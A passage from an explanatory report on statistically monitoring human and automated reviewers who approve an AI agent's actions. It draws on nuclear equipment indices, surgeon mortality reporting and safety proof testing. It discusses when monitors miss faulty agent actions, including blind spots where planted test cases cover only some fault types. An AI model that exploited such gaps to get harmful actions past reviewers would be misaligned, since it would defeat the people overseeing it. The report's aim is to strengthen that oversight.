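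These conclusions depend on the prior. If the manager starts with a 30% probability that the reviewer is inattentive, one miss makes inattention more likely than not. From 10% it takes two misses in a row, and from 1% it takes three. Two managers who see the same record and follow the same rule can therefore reach opposite decisions, and at this gate it could take years of further cases before they agree.

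The model also cannot represent a moderate decline. Suppose the catch rate falls to 80%, which is closer to an attentive reviewer's 90% than to an inattentive one's 50%. Each case then lowers the log odds of inattention by 0.15 on average, so the estimated probability of inattention tends to fall as cases accumulate, even though the reviewer is catching less. The beta model would eventually detect this decline because it allows any miss rate.

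### A decline that can begin in any month

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer stays in one state. To let a decline begin at any time, the manager also states a chance $h$ that an attentive reviewer becomes inattentive in a given month. Each month the probability of inattention $p$ then rises a little, whether or not any faulty action appears:

$$p \;\rightarrow\; p + (1-p)\,h$$

When a faulty action does arrive, the manager updates the odds as before. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic from sequential testing is the limit of this calculation as the chance of a decline approaches zero.

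The table shows how much the answer depends on $h$, assuming that faulty actions come exactly five months apart and that the reviewer has already caught many in a row.

| Monthly chance that a decline begins | Average time to a decline | Probability of inattention just before a case | After one miss | After two misses in a row | After a catch following those two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
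| 0.2% | 42 years | 2% | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| 1% | 8 years | 11% | 38% | 78% | 68% |
| 2% | 4 years | 22% | 58% | 89% | 84% |

At 1% a month, the results are close to those from the fixed 10% prior. No run of catches can push the probability much lower. A catch brings it down to 6%, and five months later it is back at 11%. If a year passes without a faulty action, it reaches 17%, whereas a CUSUM score would not change. The rising probability gives the manager a reason to check a reviewer when there has been no evidence about them for a long time.

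An organisation with one gate can't measure $h$, because it might see only one decline a decade. The obvious alternative is to estimate $h$ from other gates' records.

### Judging pumps and generators at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar shortage of evidence. Nuclear plants have emergency generators, backup pumps and valves that keep an accident from damaging the reactor core, and these seldom fail. The NRC had been tracking how long this equipment was out of service, which gave little indication of whether it would work when needed. *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (Dube, Atwood and colleagues, 2005) describes a test of a replacement measure at 20 reactors.

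The index uses the most recent three years of data. For each type of component it starts from a beta prior, or a related distribution for failures while running, and updates it with the failures and demands in that period. It then compares the average of the posterior with the industry's normal failure rate and weights the difference by how much the component matters to safety:

$$\text{contribution to the index} = \text{importance} \times \left(\frac{a+x}{a+b+n} - \text{normal failure rate}\right)$$

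The plant adds up the contributions for a whole system, along with a similar term for time out of service, to estimate how much the chance of core damage has risen. An increase of more than one in a million per year turns the system's indicator from green to white, which brings extra attention from the regulator. Because the condition of equipment changes, the NRC discards older data and starts again from the same prior with each new three-year period.

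Even regular tests produce little data. The 20 reactors together had 77 failures of monitored components in three years. One backup pump at the Millstone plant started 52 times in that period, and at the industry's normal failure rate, we would expect about 0.5 failures in that many starts.

The NRC compared three ways of estimating the current failure rate. The first, failures divided by demands, jumped around with every chance failure and flagged sound equipment too often. The second used a prior describing how long-term averages vary between plants. That prior gave little weight to large deteriorations, so the estimate tended to miss them. The NRC chose the third, which used the constrained noninformative prior. This prior has the industry average as its mean and otherwise contains as little information as possible. It offered the best compromise between false positives and false negatives.

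A calculation for the example gate shows the same pattern. Suppose an organisation looks at seven faulty actions, about three years' worth, and flags the reviewer if the estimated miss rate is above 25%.

| Estimate of the miss rate | Misses needed for a flag | Chance of flagging an attentive reviewer | Chance of not flagging an inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses divided by faulty actions | 2 | 15% | 6% |
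| Broad prior, beta(0.5, 4.5) | 3 | 3% | 23% |
| Narrow prior, beta(5, 45) | No number is enough | 0% | 100% |

With the narrow prior, even seven misses out of seven would leave the estimate at 21%. With the broad prior, it takes one more miss to flag the reviewer than with the raw proportion. Lowering the alarm limit from 25% to 20% would remove that difference, and both methods would flag the reviewer after two misses. With so few cases, changing the prior therefore has partly the same effect as changing the limit.

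#### Error rates and extra limits

NRC staff conceded that their chosen prior still gave false indications in many practical cases, and they added two limits to the index. In 17% of systems, or 24% after allowing for failures with a common cause, at least one type of component was so important that a single failure beyond the expected number could turn the indicator white. At the Palo Verde plant, one pump that failed to start pushed the index to three times the threshold for white. The first limit, which staff called a frontstop, caps the contribution of the most serious failure at half that threshold, so that no single failure can turn the indicator white.

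The backstop deals with the opposite problem, an indicator that responds too little to failures. In about one system in nine, every type of component would have needed more than 20 failures in three years to turn the indicator white. The backstop ignores safety importance and flags the system once there are too many failures to be due to chance. At the San Onofre plant, for example, where the backstop was seven failures, cooling-water pumps failed six times while the index stayed near normal.

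To set the backstop, the NRC needed to know how common degraded equipment was. It defined "degraded" as a failure rate more than five times the industry average, and found 30 examples among 2,388 estimates from different plants and periods, or 1.3%. It then chose the smallest number of failures for which sound equipment had at most a 1% chance of being flagged and at most 5% of flags would be false. The 5% condition was always stricter because degraded equipment was so rare. At the example gate, a manager who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a reviewer is inattentive would need to see four misses in a row to be 95% sure of it.

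The staff also simulated the index with equipment performing at the industry norm. In the version they considered most realistic, 4.35% of indicators were white before the extra limits were applied and 2.85% after. Each reactor has five indicators, so if they are independent, about one normally performing reactor in seven would have at least one white indicator at any given time at the lower rate. Not all of those would be false alarms, because the simulation let true failure rates vary around the norm, so some of the flagged equipment would have been worse than average.

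In the real data, the index with its frontstop turned white at two of the 77 failures. The NRC's existing inspection process also rated two failures white, but not the same two. The index flagged a pump at Braidwood that had failed three times in a year and a set of valves at Hope Creek, while the inspectors flagged one pump failure at Millstone and a generator failure at Salem. Some disagreement was expected, because the inspection process measures the risk from a particular event and the index measures performance over three years. The staff argued case by case that the index gave a better picture than the old downtime measure. But they had no independent record of which equipment had deteriorated, so the comparison can't show how often the index was right.

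### Priors that respond too slowly

Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (probabilistic safety assessment), criticised the NRC's constrained prior for keeping estimates too close to the industry average. Their example is a pump that normally fails once in a thousand starts. If it fails in 25 of 50 starts, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimated failure rate of 50%. The constrained prior gives about 5%, because it puts only one chance in a thousand on a rate above about 1%.

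This criticism applies less to most reviewers than to pumps. When the normal failure rate is low, the first parameter of the constrained prior is about 0.5, so the prior is worth roughly 0.5 divided by that rate in observations. A decline therefore takes longer to detect with this prior when the reviewer was expected to be better. The pump's prior is worth 500 starts. For an attentive reviewer who misses 10% of faulty actions, a prior with the same first parameter is worth only five cases. But an automated monitor that normally misses 1% would have a prior worth 50 cases, which take almost 21 years to arrive at the example gate.

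One alternative is a mixture prior, which combines a distribution for "good" performance with another for "degraded" performance and gives each a probability. The estimate stays close to the good state when failures are few and switches to the degraded one as they accumulate. Kelly and colleagues assumed a 1% chance that their pump was degraded, in which case its failure rate would be ten times the average. After ten failures in 50 starts, the mixture prior gives an estimated failure rate of 5.75%, about three times the constrained prior's estimate. This is still well below the observed 20%, because the assumed degradation was much milder than what happened.

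They also tested a prior with a much heavier tail, which gives more probability to extreme failure rates. This prior moderates the estimate when there are no failures or only one, but the data dominate from the second failure onward. An organisation that fears a collapse in attention but can't say how bad it would be might prefer this to a mixture prior.

The two-state reviewer model is a simple mixture in which the catch rates stay fixed and only the probability of each state changes. It needs three numbers instead of the five that a full mixture needs. The NRC found mixtures promising but did not adopt them, partly because people would first have to agree on what "good" and "degraded" meant and how likely each was. The choice of prior also comes up wherever equipment has little history. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, compared constrained weak priors with another family of weak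 priors for portable emergency equipment at nuclear plants.

### Assuming the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid arguments about the shape of a prior. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed it for safety-critical software, where the available record usually contains no serious failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains the procedure. An expert states only a few defensible beliefs, such as being 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the analyst finds the one with the most pessimistic conclusion and reports that conclusion.

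At the example gate, suppose a manager is 90% sure that the reviewer's miss rate is at most 10%, and will say nothing more. They want to be surer that it is at most 20%. If the reviewer catches every faulty action, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability at a miss rate of exactly 10% and the other 10% just above 20%. These are the values that catches separate least well. After $n$ catches, the odds that the miss rate is acceptable are

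$$9 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^n$$

In the two-state model the corresponding ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, so the odds grow much faster.

| Catches in a row needed, with no misses | Two-state model | Conservative inference | Exact bound, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 20% | 2 (10 months) | 7 (35 months) | 14 (70 months) |
| 99% confidence that the miss rate is at most 20% | 5 (25 months) | 21 (105 months) | 21 (105 months) |

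If the manager says nothing more about the prior, they need about two more years of evidence to reach 95% confidence and almost seven more to reach 99%. At 99%, their stated belief does not reduce the evidence needed below what the exact bound requires. No number of catches can make them more confident that the miss rate is at most 10%, the figure they started with, because the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining probability just above 10%, where a reviewer's record would look almost the same as at 10%.

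The worst case is less severe for a prediction about the next faulty action. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. For the same manager, the worst-case chance that the reviewer misses the next faulty action falls from 19% at the start to 11% after three catches. Most of the initial 19% comes from the possibility that the reviewer misses nearly everything, which three catches make very unlikely.

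A single miss reduces the worst-case confidence from 90% to zero, because the manager's belief is consistent with a prior in which a good reviewer never misses anything. Under that prior, one miss proves that the reviewer isn't good. Even attentive reviewers occasionally miss a faulty action, so the manager would have to state more beliefs to get a usable answer.

Suppose the manager estimates that attentive reviewers miss between 5% and 15% of faulty actions, inattentive ones miss between 40% and 60%, and the prior chance of inattention is 10%. After one miss, the probability of inattention is between 23% and 57%. After two misses, it is between 44% and 94%. If the prior chance could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range after two misses widens to 27% to 97%. The single figure of 74% leaves out this range, which matters because a manager worried about further misses would act on the upper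 figure, while one worried about accusing an attentive reviewer would act on the lower one.

Even these ranges assume that the misses are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative inference to test results that may be correlated, and finds that the worst prior can depend on whether the failures were consecutive. An agent can easily repeat a mistake that a reviewer doesn't know how to recognise. If the second miss follows automatically from the first, it adds no evidence of inattention, and in the two-state model the probability stays at 36% instead of rising to 74%.

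## Pooling evidence across approval gates

One approval gate like the example yields 2.4 faulty actions a year, and twenty such gates yield 48. If an organisation can pool the twenty records, it gets as much evidence in one year as it would get from one gate in twenty years. Pooling is most justified when the gates share an automated monitor, a set of instructions or a team of reviewers.

Pooling records from twenty similar gates also helps to measure things that one gate can barely measure. It would give an estimate of the share of faulty actions that attentive reviewers catch, accurate to within about nine percentage points after a year and five after three years. It would also show how often declines begin, since a 1% chance a month at each gate would produce about 2.4 declines a year across the twenty. If the catch rate fell only slightly, from 90% to 80%, at all twenty gates, the two-in-a-row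 rule would detect the decline after seven and a half months in the combined record, compared with twelve and a half years at a single gate.

### Separate, merged and partly pooled estimates

Suppose that after 20 months each of the twenty gates has had four faulty actions, and the reviewer at one gate caught two of them. Judged on its own record, that gate has a catch rate of 50%. If the organisation merges all the records, the gate gets the overall figure of about 90%, the same as every other gate. Partial pooling gives an estimate between these two figures, and a hierarchical model determines where it should fall.

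The model assumes that each gate has its own catch rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. If the distribution is Beta(18, 2), the average catch rate is 90%, and nine gates in ten have a rate between 77% and 98%. This distribution then acts as the prior for each gate, which the gate's own cases revise through the usual beta-binomial update. For a gate with $x$ catches in $n$ faulty actions, the estimate is

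$$\frac{18+x}{20+n} = w\,\frac{x}{n} + (1-w)\times 0.9 \qquad\qquad w = \frac{n}{n+20}$$

The gate that caught two out of four faulty actions gets an estimate of 20/24, or 83%. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage". The gate's own record gets only one sixth of the weight, and it would need 20 faulty actions, more than eight years' worth, to count as much as the average.

The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each approach in percentage points, assuming that gates vary according to a Beta(18, 2) distribution and the organisation knows this distribution.

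| Faulty actions per gate | Time | Separate | Merged | Partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 months | 14.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 8 years | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 42 years | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

After 20 months, partial pooling is far better than judging each gate alone but barely better than ignoring the differences between gates. These comparisons are also averages over all gates. Shrinkage makes the estimate worse for a gate that really is unusual, which is the kind of gate a manager needs to find when looking for an inattentive reviewer.

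### Estimating how much gates vary

In practice, the organisation does not know in advance that the distribution is Beta(18, 2), or what its parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. A full hierarchical model starts with a broad distribution over both parameters, updates it using every gate's record, and averages each gate's estimate over the values that remain plausible. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that finds the single best-fitting pair and treats it as known.

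A simple version of the shortcut compares how much the raw catch rates vary between gates with how much they would vary by chance. If the average catch rate is $m$ and each gate has had $n$ faulty actions, the expected variance is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n}\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\right)$$

The part before the bracket is the variance that chance alone would produce, which is 0.0225 with a 90% average and four faulty actions per gate. A Beta(18, 2) spread raises the variance by only 14%, to 0.0257. With twenty gates, the ratio of observed to expected variance typically moves by about 27% through chance even if all the gates are identical, so the organisation cannot tell whether they differ. More than a third of the time, the observed variance will be below the chance level even though the spread is real. Empirical Bayes then estimates the spread as zero and merges the gates completely.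 A test with an 80% chance of detecting this spread would need more than 500 gates.

AI evaluation has the same problem when each task has only a few trials. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts per task to predict how AI models would perform over 60. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error was 13.7 percentage points using each task's raw success rate and 1.4 points with pooling. On sets of 30 mathematics problems, pooling cut the error only from 12.9 points to 4.8. With 30 problems and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Twenty gates with four faulty actions each provide 80 results, about half as many.

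An organisation with few gates could base its prior on data from elsewhere. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, chose a weak beta prior from public evaluations of AI systems and updated it with at most 31 results from the system they wanted to predict. This reduced the error score by about 25% compared with always predicting 50%, a weak baseline.

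The organisation could also use judgement about how much the best and worst gates are likely to differ. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) takes this approach to hospital death rates. One candidate value for the spread would make the odds of dying 1.48 times as high at a high-mortality hospital as at a low-mortality one. A manager can argue about a ratio like this more easily than about $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

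When gates differ a lot, the distribution assumed for the variation between them also matters. *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) analyses how often nuclear plants lose their outside power supply, using 23 similar data sources. A full hierarchical model and empirical Bayes gave practically the same answer. The paper also analyses failure data for digital control equipment, where the sources varied enormously. There, changing the assumed distribution from a gamma to a lognormal raised the average failure rate from 0.09 to 1.1 but barely changed the median.

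### Shared declines and isolated declines

Pooling works best if all the reviewers get worse at the same time, for instance because they share an automated monitor and a new agent model makes mistakes that the monitor doesn't detect. The pooled record receives four faulty actions a month, so once the catch rate falls to 50%, the two-in-a-row rule detects the drop in about six weeks, compared with 30 months at a single gate.

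That comparison overstates the benefit of pooling, because the organisation could also run the same rule separately at all twenty gates. If review declines at all twenty, the first alarm comes after about 3.4 months on average. Either way, the organisation gets one false alarm every two to three years. But the merged record allows a stricter rule, which raises an alarm only after three misses in a row. That rule takes 3.5 months to detect the decline, about as long as the separate tests, and gives a false alarm only once every 23 years.

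If only one reviewer becomes less attentive, pooling evidence across gates helps very little. The overall catch rate falls from 90% to 88%, and a standard test would need about 1,470 faulty actions, or 30 years of data, to detect the change reliably.

| | All twenty reviewers decline | One reviewer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Merged catch rate | 50% | 88% |
| Two misses in a row in the merged record | 6 weeks | 19 months |
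| Two misses in a row at a single gate | 3.4 months to the first alarm anywhere | 30 months at the affected gate |

Although 19 months is shorter than 30, the merged record would produce an alarm every 27.5 months even if no reviewer had become less attentive. When only one reviewer has, both misses would come from other reviewers in 63% of alarms. Shrinkage makes the inattentive reviewer even harder to identify. With a Beta(18, 2) prior, their estimated catch rate would stay at or above 75% for five years even if they kept catching only half of all faulty actions.

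Statisticians who monitor many data streams have studied this trade-off. They can raise an alarm when the sum of the streams' CUSUM scores crosses a limit, or when the highest single score does. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) recommends the sum when all or almost all streams change and the maximum when only one or a few do. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) also notes that the sum is slow to detect a change when few streams are affected.

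Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a compromise that Xie and Siegmund developed. For each date on which a decline could have begun, let $L_i$ be the likelihood ratio of gate $i$'s cases since then. Merging the records amounts to adding up $\ln L_i$ over all gates. The compromise supposes instead that each gate has a probability $p$ of being affected, and adds up

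$$\ln(1-p+p\,L_i)$$

With $p = 0.2$, two misses at one gate add 1.76 to the total, while one miss at each of two gates adds 1.18. In the merged record, either pattern would add 3.22. A catch at another gate now subtracts 0.09 instead of 0.59, so nineteen attentive reviewers no longer cancel out the evidence against the twentieth.

Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams in which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed, keeping the total strength of the evidence the same. Methods of this type were fastest when one stream changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed. A detector that shrinks its estimates of the change did better as more streams changed. The earlier paper *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen, 2024) showed that such shrinkage shortens the delay for changes of any size when there are more than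 three streams. These results concern continuous measurements that arrive at every time step, so they may not carry over to a yes-or-no result every five months. But Halme and Koivunen also suggest running one detector for widespread changes and another for isolated ones, which an organisation with twenty gates could easily do.

### Which gates belong together

A hierarchical model with one common distribution treats the gates as exchangeable, which means that before seeing the records, the organisation has no reason to expect one gate to have a higher catch rate than another. This assumption is hard to believe for a database deletion gate and a supplier payment gate, because the faults differ and spotting them takes different skills.

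Differences in difficulty between gates can also make reviewers' attention appear to decline. Suppose attentive reviewers catch 98% of faulty actions at ten gates and 82% at the other ten, where the faults are subtler. If both groups of gates receive equal numbers of faulty actions, the merged catch rate is 90%. If the agent's work changes so that three quarters of faulty actions reach the harder gates, the merged rate falls to 86% without any change in the reviewers. That drop of four percentage points is twice what one inattentive reviewer among twenty would cause.

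Sharing tools and staff makes gates more alike and can also make their catch rates fall at the same time. If one automated monitor covers twenty gates, a fault in it is likely to affect them all, even if its catch rate differs by type of action. Twenty people who work independently might have very similar catch rates but lose attention at different times. An evaluator can reasonably pool their records to estimate an attentive reviewer's catch rate, but not to decide whether one of them has stopped reading. Where one person covers several gates, it makes more sense to combine the records by reviewer than by gate.

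Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, published hospitals' death rates after heart attacks on its Hospital Compare website, using a hierarchical model that pulled the estimates for small hospitals towards the national average. The site therefore reported that small hospitals were about average. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) asked whether this was "a discovery or an assumption". They concluded that it was a mistake, because small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates, even though each had too few patients to show that the model was wrong.

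The same could happen with approval gates. Reviewers who see a faulty action every five months may be worse at spotting one than reviewers who see one every week. A model that shrinks every gate's estimate towards a common average would hide this difference, because the rarely used gates would have the least data to pull their estimates away from the average.

George and colleagues fixed the model by letting the average depend on features such as the number of patients and nurses, which shrank each hospital's estimate towards those of similar hospitals. Kawano, Li and Parker do something similar for AI systems tested on many kinds of task, pooling evidence across a taxonomy of the tasks, in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026).

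George and colleagues also used a good test of whether a pooling model fits. They fitted models to two years of data, predicted the next six months, and checked whether the predictions for groups of hospitals added up to the actual totals. An organisation can do the same with groups of gates that it has reason to think differ. In the example with catch rates of 98% and 82%, comparing the two groups of ten after 20 months has about a two in three chance of revealing the difference. A general test for variation among the twenty gates would be much less likely to reveal it, because it doesn't use the organisation's knowledge of which gates are harder.

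### Models that let an outlier stand out

A beta distribution that fits nineteen attentive reviewers well gives almost no probability to an inattentive one. Under Beta(18, 2), only about one gate in 26,000 has a catch rate below 50%. Under this model, the most likely explanation for a run of misses is therefore bad luck.

Estimating the spread from the data helps only a little. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* warns that outlying hospitals can distort the estimated variation between hospitals. If nineteen reviewers catch exactly 90% and one catches 50%, the standard deviation across the twenty gates is almost nine percentage points. The model then corrects too little for chance differences among the nineteen, while still pulling the outlier towards the average.

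*Latent Gaussian Mixture Models for Nationwide Kidney Transplant Center Evaluation* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for US transplant centres, which had treated between 3 and 5,830 patients each. A single normal distribution made the estimates for different centres too similar, so the paper uses a mixture of several normal distributions and gives each centre a probability of belonging to each one.

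For gates, the simplest mixture is the two-state model, in which attentive reviewers catch 90% of faulty actions and inattentive reviewers catch 50%. The other gates' records now help to estimate what fraction of reviewers are inattentive. If it is one in twenty, the estimates for a reviewer who keeps catching half of all faulty actions are as follows:

| Record at the gate | Time | Beta(18, 2) estimate | Mixture estimate | Probability of inattention in the mixture |
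|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 caught | 20 months | 83% | 78% | 29% |
| 4 of 8 caught | 40 months | 79% | 60% | 76% |
| 6 of 12 caught | 60 months | 75% | 52% | 96% |

After four faulty actions, the mixture gives hardly more reason for suspicion, but after eight it has largely stopped shrinking the gate's estimate toward the pooled mean. Eight faulty actions take more than three years to accumulate, though, and the mixture still can't represent a moderate decline. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random effects normality assumption* (2024) reviews more flexible versions. In one, most studies come from a narrow normal distribution and a few from a wider one with the same mean, so an outlier doesn't need to have any particular value. Heavier-tailed distributions work similarly. With only twenty gates, though, there would be too little data to estimate the width of the second distribution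 well.

Pooling may also be unfair in principle, since it judges people partly by their colleagues' records. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier argument by He and colleagues that borrowing information from other centres is unfair when the purpose is to evaluate and rank them. In the gate example, pooling would give a reviewer who caught four out of four an estimated catch rate of 92%, and one who caught two out of four an estimate of 83%. The first reviewer could reasonably object. But judging each reviewer alone would mean telling the second that their catch rate is 50%, based on only four cases.

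Partial pooling makes accusations rarer. In *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality*, partially pooled models flagged fewer hospitals than models that estimated each hospital separately. The methods agreed on 90% to 98% of hospitals, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because every method leaves most hospitals unflagged. After correction for chance, only one of the six comparisons between methods showed excellent agreement.

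### Evidence from surgeons' death rates

In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Kate Walker, Jenny Neuburger and colleagues calculated how many operations a surgeon would need to perform before these figures could identify poor performance, defined as twice the national death rate, at a 5% significance level (2 Minute Medicine, *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*).

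Most surgeons did far too few operations for their death rates to reliably show who was performing poorly. A typical surgeon did about ten bowel cancer operations a year, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), and would have to do ten times as many for the test to identify even six in ten poor performers. Heart surgeons did about 100 operations a year, which was 75% of the number needed to identify seven in ten, according to Healio's *Public reporting of mortality rates in specialties with low surgical numbers* (2013). For hip fracture operations, the percentage was 41%.

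Harrison, Drake and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016) for six procedures with published results from 2010 to 2014. The median colon cancer surgeon had 55 cases over three years and a death rate of 3%. With that many cases, a surgeon whose true death rate was three times as high had only about a 20% chance of being flagged. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 cases. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where fewer than one patient in a thousand died, a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a career to reveal a death rate five times the average. Across the six procedures, only one surgeon's performance had been judged unacceptable.

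Detection is easier at the example gate than these figures suggest, because a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50% is a fivefold rise in the miss rate. The earlier rule of three misses in seven faulty actions catches 77% of inattentive reviewers, with a 3% risk of a false alarm. If the miss rate only doubles, which is how Walker's team defined poor performance, the chance of a flag is 15%. If it doubles at all twenty gates, the chance of detecting the change in their pooled three-year record is about 94%, again with a false-alarm risk of about 3%.

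US data show more directly how informative an individual's record is. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a study by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals over 30 months, in which the surgeon-level results had a median reliability of 0.1. Reliability here means the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences, which is the weight $w$ that a hierarchical model gives to an individual's own record. For a gate with four faulty actions, $w$ is 0.17 under Beta(18, 2).

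When individual surgeons' numbers are low, Walker's team recommended reporting by surgical team or hospital, and Harrison and colleagues recommended analysing infrequent events mostly by hospital. The figures in *value of individual surgeon performance metrics* show why pooling is attractive. Seven specialist surgeons did a median of ten resections a year each, and their median annual death rate was zero, while their network's rate was 1.8%.

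However, a hospital's figures can hide a poor surgeon. Harrison et al. acknowledge that a poor performer may be hard to identify if coworkers compensate for them. A merged record of approval gates can hide an inattentive reviewer in the same way.

Pooling over time is the other way to get more cases. With three years of data, about three quarters of surgeons had done enough hip fracture and heart operations, but only 17% had done enough bowel cancer operations and 9% enough operations on the oesophagus or stomach. With five years of data, the last two figures rose to about a third. Walker's team recommended longer periods for such specialties but, as Healio notes, cautioned that pooling over longer periods doesn't account for changes in a surgeon's skill and practice.

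This objection is more serious for an approval gate, because the manager wants to find the change. A reviewer who is attentive for four years and inattentive for the fifth has an expected catch rate of 82% over the five years, but so could a reviewer who was slightly below average throughout. Harrison and colleagues prefer to monitor consecutive cases continuously and to measure outcomes more common than death. They suggest regular internal appraisal and feedback from several of a surgeon's coworkers to identify surgeons whose colleagues are compensating for them.

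## Safety engineering: testing protection that is rarely called on

Sequential tests, priors and pooled records are all ways to learn as much as possible from the faulty actions that happen to arrive. Engineers who maintain rarely used safety equipment test it deliberately instead of waiting for an emergency. A chemical plant may have a valve that must close if the pressure rises too far, which may not happen for years. If the valve has stuck open, there is no sign of it during normal operation, and the first evidence could be an explosion. So the engineers periodically close the valve to check that it moves.

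The argument implies that an organisation with an approval gate should test its reviewers by planting faulty actions. It can plant one whenever it likes, instead of waiting five months for the agent to make a serious mistake, and it knows the right verdict immediately because it made up the action. Missing a planted action does no damage, whereas a manager who relies on real misses learns of a decline only after the reviewer has let harm through.

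### Failures that stay hidden

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) produced for its inspectors, distinguishes between safe and dangerous failures. A safe failure triggers the protection when nothing is wrong, so people notice it. A dangerous failure stops the protection from working when it is needed, and if no built-in diagnostic reveals the failure, it stays hidden. At an approval gate, a reviewer who goes on holiday without a stand-in is a safe failure, because requests pile up and somebody complains. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them is a dangerous failure, and since work moves faster than before, nobody complains.

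A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it won't work when needed. This probability rises the longer the safeguard goes unchecked, because a hidden failure becomes more likely. It falls again when a deliberate check, called a proof test, reveals the failure and someone repairs it.

Suppose a safeguard fails λ times a month on average, and engineers run a perfect test every T months. In each interval it fails about λT times. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it:

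$$\text{share of time out of action} \approx \frac{\lambda T \times T/2}{T} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to a valve that fails dangerously 0.016 times a year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test only every four years. With that test alone, the valve is out of action 3.2% of the time. Engineers can also move the valve part of the way every three months without stopping the plant. This partial test reveals just over half of the failures and reduces the time out of action to 1.5%. Running it every hour would barely improve on this, because the failures it can't reveal contribute 1.4% alone.

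### Treating the reviewer as a safeguard

Suppose that a reviewer at the example gate declines about once every 24 months and gets one planted case a month. If every planted case exposed an inattentive reviewer, the formula would put them out of action for 1/24 × 1/2, or about 2% of the time. But an inattentive reviewer still catches half of all faulty actions, so it takes two planted cases on average to expose them. The first arrives half a month after the decline begins, on average, and the next a month later. In general, if each test has a chance $d$ of revealing the problem, the average decline lasts

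$$T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right) = 1 \times (2 - 0.5) = 1.5 \text{ months}$$

With monthly planted cases, the reviewer is inattentive about 6% of the time. A manager who instead waits for the first real miss takes ten months to notice the inattention, which leaves the reviewer inattentive 29% of the time, even if every miss is discovered immediately. Averaged over attentive and inattentive periods, the reviewer catches 88% of faulty actions with planted cases and 78% without them.

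HSE limits its formula to equipment needed no more than once a year, and the example gate receives 2.4 faulty actions a year. The limit exists so that tests find a failure before a real emergency occurs, and HSE suggests that the rate of emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. With monthly planted cases at the example gate, this product is 0.2, so the formula is still a fair guide. With yearly planted cases, it would be 2.4, and most declines in the reviewer's attention would be followed by a real faulty action before the next planted case.

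The comparison with a valve is limited because a working valve passes its test practically every time, while an attentive reviewer misses one planted case in ten. If the manager treats every miss as a sign that the reviewer has become less attentive, there will be a false alarm every ten months but a real decline only every 24 months, so about 70% of alarms will be false.

A stuck valve stays stuck until someone frees it, but a reviewer who has been sleeping badly may recover in a few weeks. If spells of inattention end by themselves after a month on average, a monthly planted case will catch only about 39% of them. Even when it catches one, the reviewer may have recovered by the time the manager responds.

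Most importantly, testing affects how reviewers behave. A reviewer who knows that planted cases exist has a reason to read carefully, and one who has just missed one will probably read the next request twice. Planted cases can therefore improve attention as well as measure it, so good results don't show how the same reviewer would do if the tests stopped.

Planted cases can miss some kinds of fault, just as a proof test can leave parts of a valve untested. HSE lists incomplete test methods among the reasons proof tests overlook failures. Suppose that two in five declines in reviewers' attention affect only faults that the planted cases never include, such as subtle errors in payments when every planted case is a file deletion. These declines would take at least ten months to show up in real misses. Even if the other three in five last only 1.5 months, the average decline lasts at least 4.9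 months, and planting more deletions cannot bring it below four.

### Planted weapons at airports

Baggage screeners face the same problem, because passengers rarely carry bombs. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds stored images of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), 1% to 4% of bag images contain one of these added weapons.

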